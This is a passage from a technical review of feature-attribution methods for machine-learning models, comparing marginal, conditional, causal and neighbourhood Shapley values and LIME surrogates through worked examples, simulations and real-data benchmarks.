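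A defender of the marginal expectation can answer that the second model does use x2, so a nonzero value for x2 is accurate. This is true of the function as a whole, and it would matter to an engineer about to use the model on a different population. It matters less to a person whose case, like nearly everyone's, is unaffected by the extra 10. The artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates also create a security problem. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but not on these inputs, so the explanation makes a discriminatory model look fair.

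Conditioning blocks this attack only if the estimate of the conditional distribution is good. It also gives the same values to two models that agree on all real cases, even if they use different columns. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two averages a catch-22 and conclude that people should avoid Shapley values as measures of importance except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. Their examples support the weaker conclusion that neither average is safe as a default when features are strongly correlated.

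### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that marginal values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how a particular program works, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit someone using the model to learn about the world.

For the first use, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by one kind of Shapley value or the other, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much more with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment also assumes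 that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others, which may be false for features such as income and debt.

For the second use, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a causal gene that the Lasso had dropped still got credit through the genes correlated with it.

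Chen and colleagues then found a faster solution. An Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while computing the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. Someone who wants credit shared among correlated features can therefore build the sharing into the model and keep the simpler average, but only if they can choose the model, which an auditor of someone else's black box can't do.

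The division by purpose is useful, but the label "true to the data" is too strong. A conditional Shapley value describes the information a feature provides about the model's output, and a poor model's output may have little to do with the actual outcome. Even with a perfect model, the information a feature provides about the outcome is not the same as its effect on the outcome.

### Keeping the artificial inputs plausible

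Several proposals still intervene on inputs but exclude implausible ones. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) fix the features in S by intervention and average only over inputs inside a chosen region, such as the region where the data density exceeds a threshold. In practice, they use a classifier to identify which points belong to the region.

In the opening example, the region could be the band where x1 and x2 differ by at most 1.5, which contains about 98% of the population. The method, called ManifoldShap, would then be unaffected by the second model's extra 10. But with x2 fixed at 1, the band excludes every x1 below −0.5, so the average of x1 rises from 0 to 0.49. For f = x1, the attributions become about 1.76 and 0.24. The unused feature x2 again gets some credit, though less than under conditioning, and the amount depends on the width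 of the band. ManifoldShap therefore gives up part of the dummy property in exchange for protection against extrapolation.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) goes further and multiplies the model's output by the density of the data at each input. It restates the dummy axiom so that a feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x2 gets about 48% of the credit for f = x1 at (2, 1), because x1 = 2 is much more plausible with x2 = 1 than with x2 = 0. The attributions add up to the density-weighted output, which few users have asked about, rather than to the prediction.

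When an exact rule relates the features, an explainer doesn't need to estimate a density. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) extracts such rules from the database that supplied the features. In its loan example, age determines life stage, but Kernel SHAP may fix an applicant's age at 35 and copy the life stage "older" from another applicant, which is an impossible combination. RelShap allows only combinations that satisfy the rules. For this applicant, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23, while RelShap gave life stage zero and ranked age first.

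Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a function that depends only on whether age exceeds 50, except for an added term that is nonzero only for impossible combinations of age and life stage. These combinations made up 31.8% of evaluations for Kernel SHAP, 4.8% for an estimated conditional distribution, 5.1% for ManifoldShap and none for RelShap. As the added term grew, Kernel SHAP increasingly ranked life stage above age. Rankings from the conditional method and ManifoldShap changed less, but both methods still put life stage first for a substantial share of people.

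The figures for impossible combinations are clear evidence about extrapolation, but the rankings are harder to interpret. If everyone in a life stage is on the same side of 50, knowing the life stage is as good as knowing the age, and exact conditional Shapley values give the two features equal credit. Small estimation errors can then put life stage first. RelShap also depends on correct rules, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that rules inferred from small datasets can be false. When two features have a correlation of 0.8 but every combination is possible, there is no rule to enforce, so RelShap uses the marginal expectation.

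### Adding causal knowledge

Neither average accounts for why two features are correlated. Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values in 2020 to do this. They define v(S) as the expected output when someone intervenes on the features in S in the world, which also changes whatever those features cause. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) argue in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that the standard axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. They average only over orders of adding features that agree with what is known about cause and effect, such as those that place causes before their effects.

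The table applies the four definitions to f = x1 at (2, 1). Each cell gives the attributions of x1 and x2.

| | x1 causes x2 | x2 causes x1 | A hidden cause drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Conditional | 1.6, 0.4 | 1.6, 0.4 | 1.6, 0.4 |
| Causal | 2, 0 | 1.6, 0.4 | 2, 0 |
| Asymmetric, conditional | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.6, 0.4 |

The middle column shows what the causal variants add. If x2 causes x1, changing x2 would change x1 and so the output, even though the program never uses x2 itself. Credit for x2 then describes this effect in the world. The asymmetric values credit x2 with the part of x1's effect that we would expect from knowing x2, and credit x1 with the rest. With two features, this is the same as break-down in a single order, except that causal knowledge sets the order instead of the greedy search.

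van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply asymmetric values to the survival of 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Adding genetic data to clinical variables often improves predictions very little, which can suggest that genes do not matter. But genes may act through the state of the disease, which is already in the model. With genes, disease state and one other variable, three of the six orders put genes before disease state, and the asymmetric value averages only those three.

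van de Wiel and colleagues argue that this calls for the conditional expectation, because the marginal one ignores the very dependence that gives the order its meaning. The opening example supports them. For f = x1, the marginal contributions are 2 and 0 in either order, so restricting the orders would change nothing.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticize all four definitions using a case where x1 causes x2 and both enter the model. Marginal values miss the influence that x1 has through x2. Conditional values credit x2 for x1's influence, although x2 cannot affect x1. Causal values set x2 to its observed value without the x1 that helped produce it. Asymmetric values always place x1 first, so x1 gets no share of the effect the two features have only in combination. Their method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to each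 arrow in the causal diagram instead of to each feature. They prove that only DAG-SHAP satisfies four properties, but they chose those properties, and a user who wants to know how the program responds to its inputs has no reason to require all of them.

The methods above explain a model's output. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider how to explain the outcome itself. In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient ate breakfast despite being told not to. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. If the reading is 130, their formula gives a probability of diabetes of about 99% for a patient who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate and under 0.1% for one who ate 100 grams, because a large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes. Conditional Shapley values therefore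 treat a light breakfast as evidence for diabetes. For the patient who ate 20 grams, they attribute about 41 percentage points to breakfast, although breakfast and diabetes are independent.

Statisticians call this collider bias. Two independent causes of the same measurement become correlated once we know the measurement. Martin and Haufe avoid it by intervening on the other features instead of observing them, while still observing the feature whose importance they are measuring. Setting the glucose reading to 130 would tell us nothing about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. Glucose keeps its 44 points.

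The two numbers now add up to 44, although the probability has risen by 84 points from the population rate of 15%, so the correction loses local accuracy. The attribution also no longer describes the program. A good diagnostic model does lower its prediction when someone enters a larger breakfast, and an auditor who read the zero as a fact about the program would be wrong. The method needs a known causal diagram and two fitted models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features. It seems best suited to small scientific problems where researchers are interested in the outcome.

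### Whether surrogates have the same problem

Sarpong and Commey compare the choice of LIME's perturbation distribution to the choice of the value function v for Shapley values. A user of Shapley values decides what it means for a feature to be absent, and a user of LIME decides which neighbourhood counts as local. Default LIME has the same weakness as the marginal expectation. It draws each feature separately, so the model's behaviour on impossible inputs can affect LIME's coefficients.

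In the model with the extra 10, the effect on a surrogate's slopes can be large. With independent normal points centred on (2, 1) and a kernel of width 1, the slopes change from 1 and 0 to about 1.54 and −0.54. Sampling closer to x* fixes this. If the points have a standard deviation of 0.3 around x*, practically none of them reach the region where the extra 10 applies, and the slopes return to 1 and 0. Marginal Shapley values can't be fixed this way because they have to combine x1 = 2 with the whole population's values of x2.

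Drawing correlated points also keeps a surrogate away from impossible inputs, and it seems to avoid the drawback of conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use. If the weighted points follow a normal distribution, each of the surrogate's slopes is an average gradient of f, so an unused feature gets zero however strongly it is correlated with a used one and however much f curves.

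The guarantee depends on the normal distribution. Suppose the model is f = x1², x1 is standard normal, and x2 equals x1² plus independent noise with a variance of 1. A linear surrogate fitted without a kernel gives x1 a slope of 0 and x2 a slope of two thirds. The explanation therefore attributes the prediction entirely to x2, which the model does not use. This happens because a straight line in x1 cannot fit the curve, while x2 is correlated with x1². With a narrow enough kernel, the curve is nearly straight within the neighbourhood and the false attribution disappears.

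When features are correlated, converting them to zeros and ones can also give an unused feature a nonzero coefficient, even if the model is linear. With f = x1 again, equal weights, and points drawn from the correlated normal population, a surrogate fitted only to whether each feature is in its top quarter has coefficients of about 1.37 for x1 and 0.58 for x2. The x2 coefficient is nonzero because x2's bin carries information about where x1 lies within its own bin. Drawing the features independently from the same ranges gives coefficients of about 1.69 and 0. Replacing LIME's sampler with a more realistic one would therefore bring the dispute over unused features into LIME, unless the user also dropped the bins.

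Changing how the samples are drawn does not remove the breakfast problem. In Martin and Haufe's example, the log odds of diabetes are a linear function of the two features, so any linear surrogate for the log odds has a slope of 0.4 per unit of glucose and −0.16 per gram of carbohydrate. Both slopes describe the model correctly, but the second would mislead a patient who took it as advice about breakfast.

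## Simulations in which the right answer is known

After choosing between the conditional and the marginal expectation, researchers still need to know whether a program can estimate the chosen one from a few thousand rows of data. They can't test this on real data, because nobody knows the true conditional distributions. Aas and colleagues therefore chose the features' distribution themselves, fitted a model to data drawn from it, and calculated the conditional Shapley values from the known distribution. They then measured how far each estimator's attributions were from these true values, averaged over features and test cases.

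### Kernel SHAP with correlated features

The smaller experiments had three features, which followed a normal distribution, a skewed distribution with heavy tails, or a mixture of two normal clusters. In the normal case, every pair of features had the same correlation, set between 0 and 0.98. The outcome was either a sum of the features or a sum of three step functions, plus a little noise. Linear regression modelled the plain sum, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, modelled the step functions. Each setting had ten batches, each with 2,000 new training points and 100 test points, so every error figure is an average over 1,000 explained predictions.

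With normal features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP was accurate at zero correlation but worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The definitions show how large its error is. For f = x1 + x2 + x3, Kernel SHAP gives each feature its own value, while the conditional Shapley value of x1 is

φ_1 = x1 + c·(x1 − (x2 + x3)/2), with c = [(1 + 2ρ)(2 + ρ)/(1 + ρ) − 2]/3.

At (2, 1, 1) with ρ = 0.5, Kernel SHAP gives 2, 1 and 1, while the conditional values are 2.44, 0.78 and 0.78. The average difference over the population is about 0.05 at a correlation of 0.05, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.98. It is smaller at 0.98 than at 0.5 because three almost identical features get almost equal shares under either definition. Kernel SHAP's attributions average 0.8 in size, so an error of 0.05 matters little in practice, but an error of 0.31 is substantial.

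Kernel SHAP was also less accurate than the alternatives in the experiments with skewed or clustered features, but the most accurate alternative varied. Assuming a normal distribution worked best when the features were normal. With two clusters, weighting training rows by their similarity to x* worked better, especially when the clusters were far apart. No rule for choosing the bandwidth was always best. The statistical criterion did better than a fixed bandwidth of 0.1 for the linear model with normal features, but worse when the features were skewed.

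The XGBoost experiments included TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models that was supposed to account for some of the dependence between features. It was only slightly better than Kernel SHAP with normal or skewed features, and worse when the features formed two clusters.

Aas and colleagues also ran experiments with ten features, nine of which influenced the outcome. The table gives the errors for an XGBoost model with skewed, heavy-tailed features.

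| Estimator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Multivariate normal | 0.377 |
| Weighted rows, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Weighted rows for up to three fixed features, copula for more | 0.236 |
| Weighted rows for up to three fixed features, normal for more | 0.199 |

The best estimator's error was about a sixth of Kernel SHAP's. The copula did worse than the plain normal distribution, even though only the copula can reproduce skewed features. Aas and colleagues devised the combined estimators while running these experiments and set the limit of three features ad hoc, so the results may slightly overstate the combined estimators' advantage over plain weighted rows. Their advantage over Kernel SHAP is far too large to be explained this way.

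### Accuracy against computing time

Olsen and colleagues compared many more estimators, using eight normally distributed features, 1,000 training points and 250 test points. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the correlation fell with distance in the list. When neighbours had a correlation of 0.5, the first and last features were practically independent. The models ranged from linear regression to sums of cosines with non-linear interactions.

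Estimators that assumed a normal distribution were the most accurate in most settings with correlated features, as expected, since the data were normal. When Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with the skewed Burr distribution, an estimator that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate, and VAEAC, the neural network that learns to fill in masked features, was generally second. The normal estimator did worse. The results for VAEAC and the other estimators that don't assume a particular distribution are more useful to someone who doesn't know the distribution.

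Among those, the generative methods, VAEAC and ctree, did well at low and moderate correlations. Fitting a separate regression for each subset of features did relatively better as the correlation rose, provided the regression could represent the model. Linear regressions were excellent when the model was linear but poor when it contained products of features. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves of weighted sums of the features, was a good choice at a correlation of 0.9. Unlike a sum of separate curves in x1 and x2, it can represent a product, because x1·x2 equals ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4.

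Kernel SHAP's simple averaging was among the better methods when the features were independent. It also did relatively better with only 100 training points, where the other methods had little data to learn the dependence from, and relatively worse with 5,000 or more.

The table shows computing times for one of the harder models at a correlation of 0.5.

| Estimator | Preparation | Explaining 250 predictions |
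|---|---|---|
| Linear regression per subset | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Projection pursuit per subset | 1 min 39 s | 0.3 seconds |
| Random forest per subset | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
| One neural network for all subsets | 7.5 hours | 2 seconds |
| ctree | 3 seconds | 14 minutes |
| VAEAC | 56 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Multivariate normal | almost none | 37 minutes |

The normal estimator took 37 minutes, of which about 35 were spent querying the black box in the table. With 250 draws for each of 254 subsets and 250 predictions, it needs almost 16 million model outputs. A linear model produced them in three seconds. The comparison also somewhat favours the regressions on accuracy, because Olsen and colleagues tuned most of them and left the sampling methods at their default settings.

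*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of training data as part of its input and predicts new rows without further training, so the same network can serve as the regression for every subset. On one of the hardest models from the 2023 comparison, TabPFN was more accurate than the generative methods at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 and close to them at 0.3. Estimators that assumed a normal distribution were still the most accurate, but they again lost much of their accuracy on Burr data. When the black box is not smooth, tree-based regressions remain slightly more accurate than TabPFN but take much longer.

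Olsen and colleagues also used their simulations to check a score that doesn't need the true Shapley values. It is the average squared difference between f(x*) and the estimate of v(S), over all subsets and test cases. Even a perfect estimate of v(S) would have a positive score, because the features in S don't determine the output completely. That part of the score is the same for every estimator, so a lower score indicates a better estimate, but the score cannot show how close the best estimator is to the truth. In the simulations, it ranked the estimators in nearly the same order as their true errors did.

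### Confidence intervals for importance over a population

The studies above compare point estimates, which come without any indication of how uncertain they are. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, constructs confidence intervals, but for a feature's importance over a whole population, not for its contribution to one prediction. The method starts from the value function

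V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S))²],

where v(S) now varies from case to case. V(S) is the negative of the average squared error that someone makes when guessing the model's output from the features in S alone. A feature's importance is its Shapley value under V. For a linear model with independent features of variance 1, it equals the squared coefficient, so a coefficient of 2 gives an importance of 4.

The estimator approximates v(S) by averaging 20 draws from an estimated conditional distribution. Squaring the resulting error would add the noise of that average to the importance. Gnasso therefore splits the draws into two groups of ten, calculates the error with each group and multiplies the two errors. The noise in the two groups is independent, so it cancels on average.

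In the first simulation, the model had five independent normal features with coefficients 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and each dataset had 500 rows. Over 100 datasets, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With only 100 datasets, this is roughly the range that 95% coverage would produce. The related significance test falsely flagged an irrelevant feature in 5% of runs, the intended rate, and detected a feature with a coefficient of 0.25 in 99%.

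The intervals failed when the first two features were strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, they contained the true importance only 73% of the time for x1 and 68% for x2. In a separate run at the same correlation, coverage for x1 fell from 76% with 500 rows to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The estimates were right on average, but the method understated how much they varied between datasets. Their standard deviations at those three sizes were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46, while the reported standard errors were 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15.

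The small number of feature orders sampled is a more likely cause of this than the near-collinearity of the two features, which is Gnasso's explanation. At a correlation of 0.9, x1 contributes 8.41 when it comes before x2 in the order and 0.76 when it comes after. The method draws 30 random orders for each of three parts of the data and seems to use the same 30 for every row in a part. The share of these 90 orders in which x1 comes first then varies by about 5 percentage points between runs, which moves the estimate by about 0.40 however many rows there are. Combining this variation with the reported standard errors gives standard deviations of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, very close to the observed ones. If this is right, a program could easily fix the problem by using all 120 possible orders of the five features.

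A wrong assumption about the distribution also reduced coverage. When low values of x1 and x2 occurred together more often than a Gaussian copula allows, coverage fell to 80% for x1 and 88% for x2.

### Testing surrogates on models that people can read

The simplest way to know which features a model uses is to choose a model that can be inspected. The experiments in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME did this with reviews of books and DVDs. The researchers trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, then asked LIME for a ten-word explanation as if the models were black boxes. On average, LIME's list included over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. Ten words picked at random from a review with 100 different words would include about 10% of the words the model had used.

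A method that removed one word at a time did much worse than LIME on decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. LIME removes many words at once in varying combinations, which reveals when a prediction depends on several words together.

The result is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in a text when there are few of them. It doesn't test whether the coefficients have the right size or sign, and it provides little evidence about default LIME on tables of numbers.

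In another of the 2016 experiments, the researchers randomly labelled a quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they deleted those words. A simulated user tried to identify such predictions by deleting the words from the surrogate and checking whether its output changed. LIME did better than three alternatives for all the classifiers, including opaque ones. However, the test favoured LIME, because LIME fits its text surrogates to reviews with words deleted.

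### A surrogate near a jump, and Shapley values for a neighbourhood

A surrogate can be wrong when x* is close to a place where the model's behaviour changes. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that equals 2·x2² when x1 is above 0 and −x2² otherwise. At x2 = 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x1 passes 0. When x1 is below 0, raising x2 from 2 lowers the output, but the local linear fit in the paper's experiment gave x2 a positive attribution whenever x1 was between −0.4 and 0.

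The slope of f in x2 is −4 to the left of the jump and 8 to the right, and a linear surrogate averages the two. If more than a third of the weight lies on the right, the average is positive. With normally distributed points centred on x*, this happens when x* is less than 0.43 standard deviations to the left of the jump. A narrower neighbourhood shrinks the misleading zone but doesn't remove it.

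Ordinary SHAP has a different limitation here, which is that its attribution for x1 does not depend on how close x* is to the jump. For independent standard normal features, the marginal Shapley value of x1 at x2 = 2 is 3.75 everywhere to the right of the jump and −3.75 everywhere to the left. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that default LIME's attribution for x1 was also constant on each side. They argue that x1 should matter more when x* is close to the jump, where a small change in x1 would reverse the sign of the output.

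Their proposal, Neighbourhood SHAP, compares x* with similar cases instead of the whole population. Like marginal SHAP, it fixes the features in S and takes the remaining values from rows of data, but it gives less weight to rows that are farther from x* on the features outside S. The row-weighting estimator of Aas and colleagues instead measures distance on the features in S. Changing the bandwidth in Neighbourhood SHAP changes only the weights, so a user can plot the attributions over a range of bandwidths without querying the model again.

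The table gives the marginal and neighbourhood values for two points to the left of the jump, using a kernel with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Point | SHAP for x1 and x2 | Neighbourhood SHAP for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 2) | −3.75, −0.75 | −3.65, −0.57 |
| (−2, 2) | −3.75, −0.75 | 0.00, −1.24 |

The two methods give nearly the same attributions close to the jump. Neighbourhood SHAP attributes nothing to x1 far from the jump, because all similar cases lie on the same side of it.

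The attributions still sum to f(x*) minus a baseline, but the baseline is a local average. For x1·x2 at (2, 1), with correlated features and the kernel used for the earlier surrogates (σ = 1), the baseline rises from 0.8 to 1.16 and each feature's attribution falls from 0.6 to 0.42. As the bandwidth shrinks, all the attributions go to zero, because the cases x* is compared with become nearly identical to it. Narrow bandwidths again make the estimates noisy, and with many features it is hard to judge which cases are similar.

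Comparing a case with similar ones can reverse the sign of an attribution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's prediction of daily bicycle rentals for a hot day. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value, but Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow kernel gave it a negative one. Rentals rise with temperature overall (a correlation of 0.47), but among similarly hot days the correlation was only −0.08, which is weak evidence that extra heat reduces rentals.

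A narrow neighbourhood also produces fewer off-distribution points, so it is harder to build a model that behaves well only on an explainer's artificial inputs. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a model that used race for real cases and an unrelated column for artificial ones. For ten people, the unrelated column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race got a larger share of the attribution than under Kernel SHAP.

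### The truth depends on the researchers' definition

In all these simulations, the researchers know the function and the data, but they still have to decide which quantity counts as the right answer. A simulation can rank estimators of the chosen quantity but can't show that it is the one a user needs.

Aas and colleagues define the truth as the conditional Shapley value. In their ten-feature linear model, the tenth feature has no influence on the outcome, but at a correlation of 0.5, its conditional Shapley value is about 1.22 when it is 1 and the other features are all 0. Kernel SHAP gives it a value close to zero, and Aas and colleagues count the difference as Kernel SHAP's error. If they had defined the truth as the marginal Shapley value, the same difference would have counted as an error for the conditional estimators, and Kernel SHAP would have been nearly perfect at every correlation.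 Their results are strong evidence that Kernel SHAP estimates conditional Shapley values poorly, but they don't address Janzing and colleagues' argument that the marginal values are the right ones to estimate.

Gnasso estimates both conditional and marginal importance on the same data, showing that the right answer depends on the definition. The model is f = 2·x1 + x3, which doesn't use x2, but x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The true conditional importance of x2 is 1.28 and its true marginal importance is 0. Both estimators were right about x2 by their own definitions. Over 60 datasets, x2 was significant every time with the conditional estimator and in 5% of cases with the marginal estimator, which is the expected rate of false alarms.

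A third definition of importance does not depend on the model. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) count a feature as important only if it has some statistical association with the outcome. They generated images of two classes and trained linear classifiers on them. Some pixels, known as suppressor variables, contained no information about the class, but the classifiers could use them to cancel noise in other pixels. Most of the explanation methods tested, including LIME and SHAP, could not distinguish the suppressors from the pixels that differed between the classes.

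The thermometer with drift is an example of a suppressor. Suppose x1 is the reading, equal to the temperature plus the drift, and x2 is the drift, with everything measured from its average. The model x1 − x2 then recovers the temperature exactly. If temperature and drift are independent with variance 1, the point (1, 2) has a prediction of −1, and the methods give these answers:

| | Reading | Drift |
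|---|---|---|
| Slopes of a linear surrogate | 1 | −1 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 1 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Drift should get zero by Wilming and colleagues' standard, so all three methods fail. Conditioning doesn't help, because of the same collider bias as in the breakfast example. Wilming and colleagues worry about a doctor whose diagnostic model uses a patient's sex to correct a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. The doctor may see sex in the explanation and wrongly conclude that it is related to the disease.

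The 2016 LIME experiments used the opposite standard, under which an explanation should list every feature the model uses, including suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that the best possible model for such data gives the suppressor a nonzero weight. LIME fails the test of Wilming and colleagues because its surrogate copies the model accurately, including this weight.

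## Comparisons on real data

### One wine explained with four packages

Staniak and Biecek compared the four R packages on one Portuguese red wine. A support vector machine, which can fit curved relationships, predicts a quality of 5.03 for this wine, compared with an average prediction of 5.61. The table gives the results from the journal version of their article, except for the column of converted slopes, which is calculated from their figures.

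| Measurement | live: slope | live: slope converted to a contribution | Break-down | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.20 | −0.21 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| Volatile acidity | −1.43 | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Sulphates | 2.56 | −0.24 | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| Citric acid | −0.66 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Fixed acidity | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| pH | −0.82 | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Total for all 11 | – | −0.80 | −0.58 | −0.70 |

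Alcohol's positive slope is consistent with its negative contributions. The slope means that one more percentage point of alcohol would raise the predicted quality by about 0.2 points. The contributions mean that this wine's below-average alcohol content, 9.4%, lowers its prediction by about 0.3 points compared with the average wine. Slopes also depend on the units of measurement. Density has by far the steepest slope, −25.69, but break-down gives it a contribution of only −0.03, because wines differ very little in density.

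We convert a slope to a contribution by multiplying it by the distance between the wine's value and an average. The live package has a plot that does this, but its contributions add up to only −0.07. The plot apparently uses the distance from the average of live's artificial points, and only about one in 11 of those points has a changed alcohol value. Multiplying these distances by 11 gives approximate distances from the population average, which we used for the converted column. The converted contributions total −0.80, overshooting the true gap of −0.58, because a surrogate fitted around one wine doesn't necessarily predict the population average correctly.

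Break-down and Shapley values measure the same kind of quantity, and both packages estimate the marginal expectation. But the two methods disagree about sulphates, which break-down fixes third, after alcohol and volatile acidity. Staniak and Biecek call the step-up and step-down versions of break-down consistent. This is true for alcohol, volatile acidity and sulphates, but the contribution of citric acid falls from 0.14 to 0.06, and that of fixed acidity changes from 0.02 to −0.01.

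Some of the remaining differences are noise. The Shapley values add up to −0.70 instead of −0.58, too large a discrepancy to be rounding, because the iml package estimates them from randomly sampled orders. In their earlier preprint, Staniak and Biecek used a different package and got −0.22 for alcohol, −0.19 for sulphates and −0.04 for fixed acidity, which with the other eight values add up to the gap within rounding error. Alcohol's Shapley value therefore differs more between the preprint and the journal version than it does from break-down's −0.32 in the journal version.

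The slopes from live changed even more. The preprint fitted 500 equally weighted points, while the journal version fitted 2,000 points, weighted by default with a Gaussian kernel. The slope for chlorides went from 1.12 to −2.57, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. These intervals reflect the scatter of the artificial points around the fitted line and don't account for the choice of points or weights.

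The lime package reported a fit of 0.12, so its surrogate accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in the model's output. Its list of 11 features includes the wine's actual quality rating, which the model does not use, and omits fixed acidity. The likely reason is that the code passed lime the whole row of data, including the outcome.

### Scoring estimates of the conditional expectation

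Olsen and colleagues compared estimators of conditional Shapley values on four public datasets, where the true values are unknown. They scored each estimator by the average squared difference between f(x*) and its estimate of v(S), a measure they had checked in their simulations. They point out that this score measures error in v(S), not in the Shapley values, where errors for different subsets may cancel. The table shows some of their results. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

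| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectation | 8.67 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Multivariate normal | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Linear regression per subset | 1.68 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Random forest per subset | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |

The abalone results use seven body measurements of shellfish, with an average correlation of 0.89. The marginal expectation does far worse on them than the other estimators. In the Adult data, from the 1994 US census, the numeric features are almost uncorrelated, but the marginal expectation still does worse than the best estimators. Some of the other features overlap heavily. For example, one column gives a person's education as a category and another gives it as a number.

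Regressions did best when they had the same form as the black box. The wine model was a random forest, and random forests estimated v(S) best. The diabetes model was linear in the features, and linear regressions tied for first in less than two seconds. A wrong assumption can be worse than ignoring dependence, as it was for an estimator that assumed a Burr distribution and scored 0.202 on the wine data. On the Adult data, accuracy also required much more computing, with random forests taking 98 days of processor time and the marginal expectation taking 70 minutes.

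The target for this score is the conditional expectation, so the marginal expectation necessarily scores worse when features are dependent, regardless of which of the two an explanation should use.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 24 thought that attribution sizes from different methods were not directly comparable. They therefore measured whether two explanations have the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, and how well their full rankings correlate.

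On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, the methods agreed most on which features were in the top five. This is a weak test, because two random choices of five features out of seven overlap by 71% on average. The full rankings were less similar. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

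Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, agreed strongly. So did Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, which both measure contributions. Slope methods disagreed strongly with contribution methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this split but don't attribute it to the difference between slopes and contributions.

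The results for LIME and Kernel SHAP on images are consistent with the same explanation. Both methods switch the same image regions on and off, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The top regions had the same position and sign 82% of the time, although the images may have had few regions to rank. On news texts, by contrast, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

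### Stability under repetition and small changes

Differences between two methods' explanations are hard to interpret if either method's results vary from run to run. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in the Adult data several times with different random seeds. The median correlation between feature rankings from two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Relative to the total size of the attributions, age's attribution varied about five times as much under LIME as under Kernel SHAP. However, Kernel SHAP used about 60,000 model outputs per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. Kernel SHAP also seems to have used the same 40 comparison rows in every run, so the results would not include the variation that comes from choosing them.

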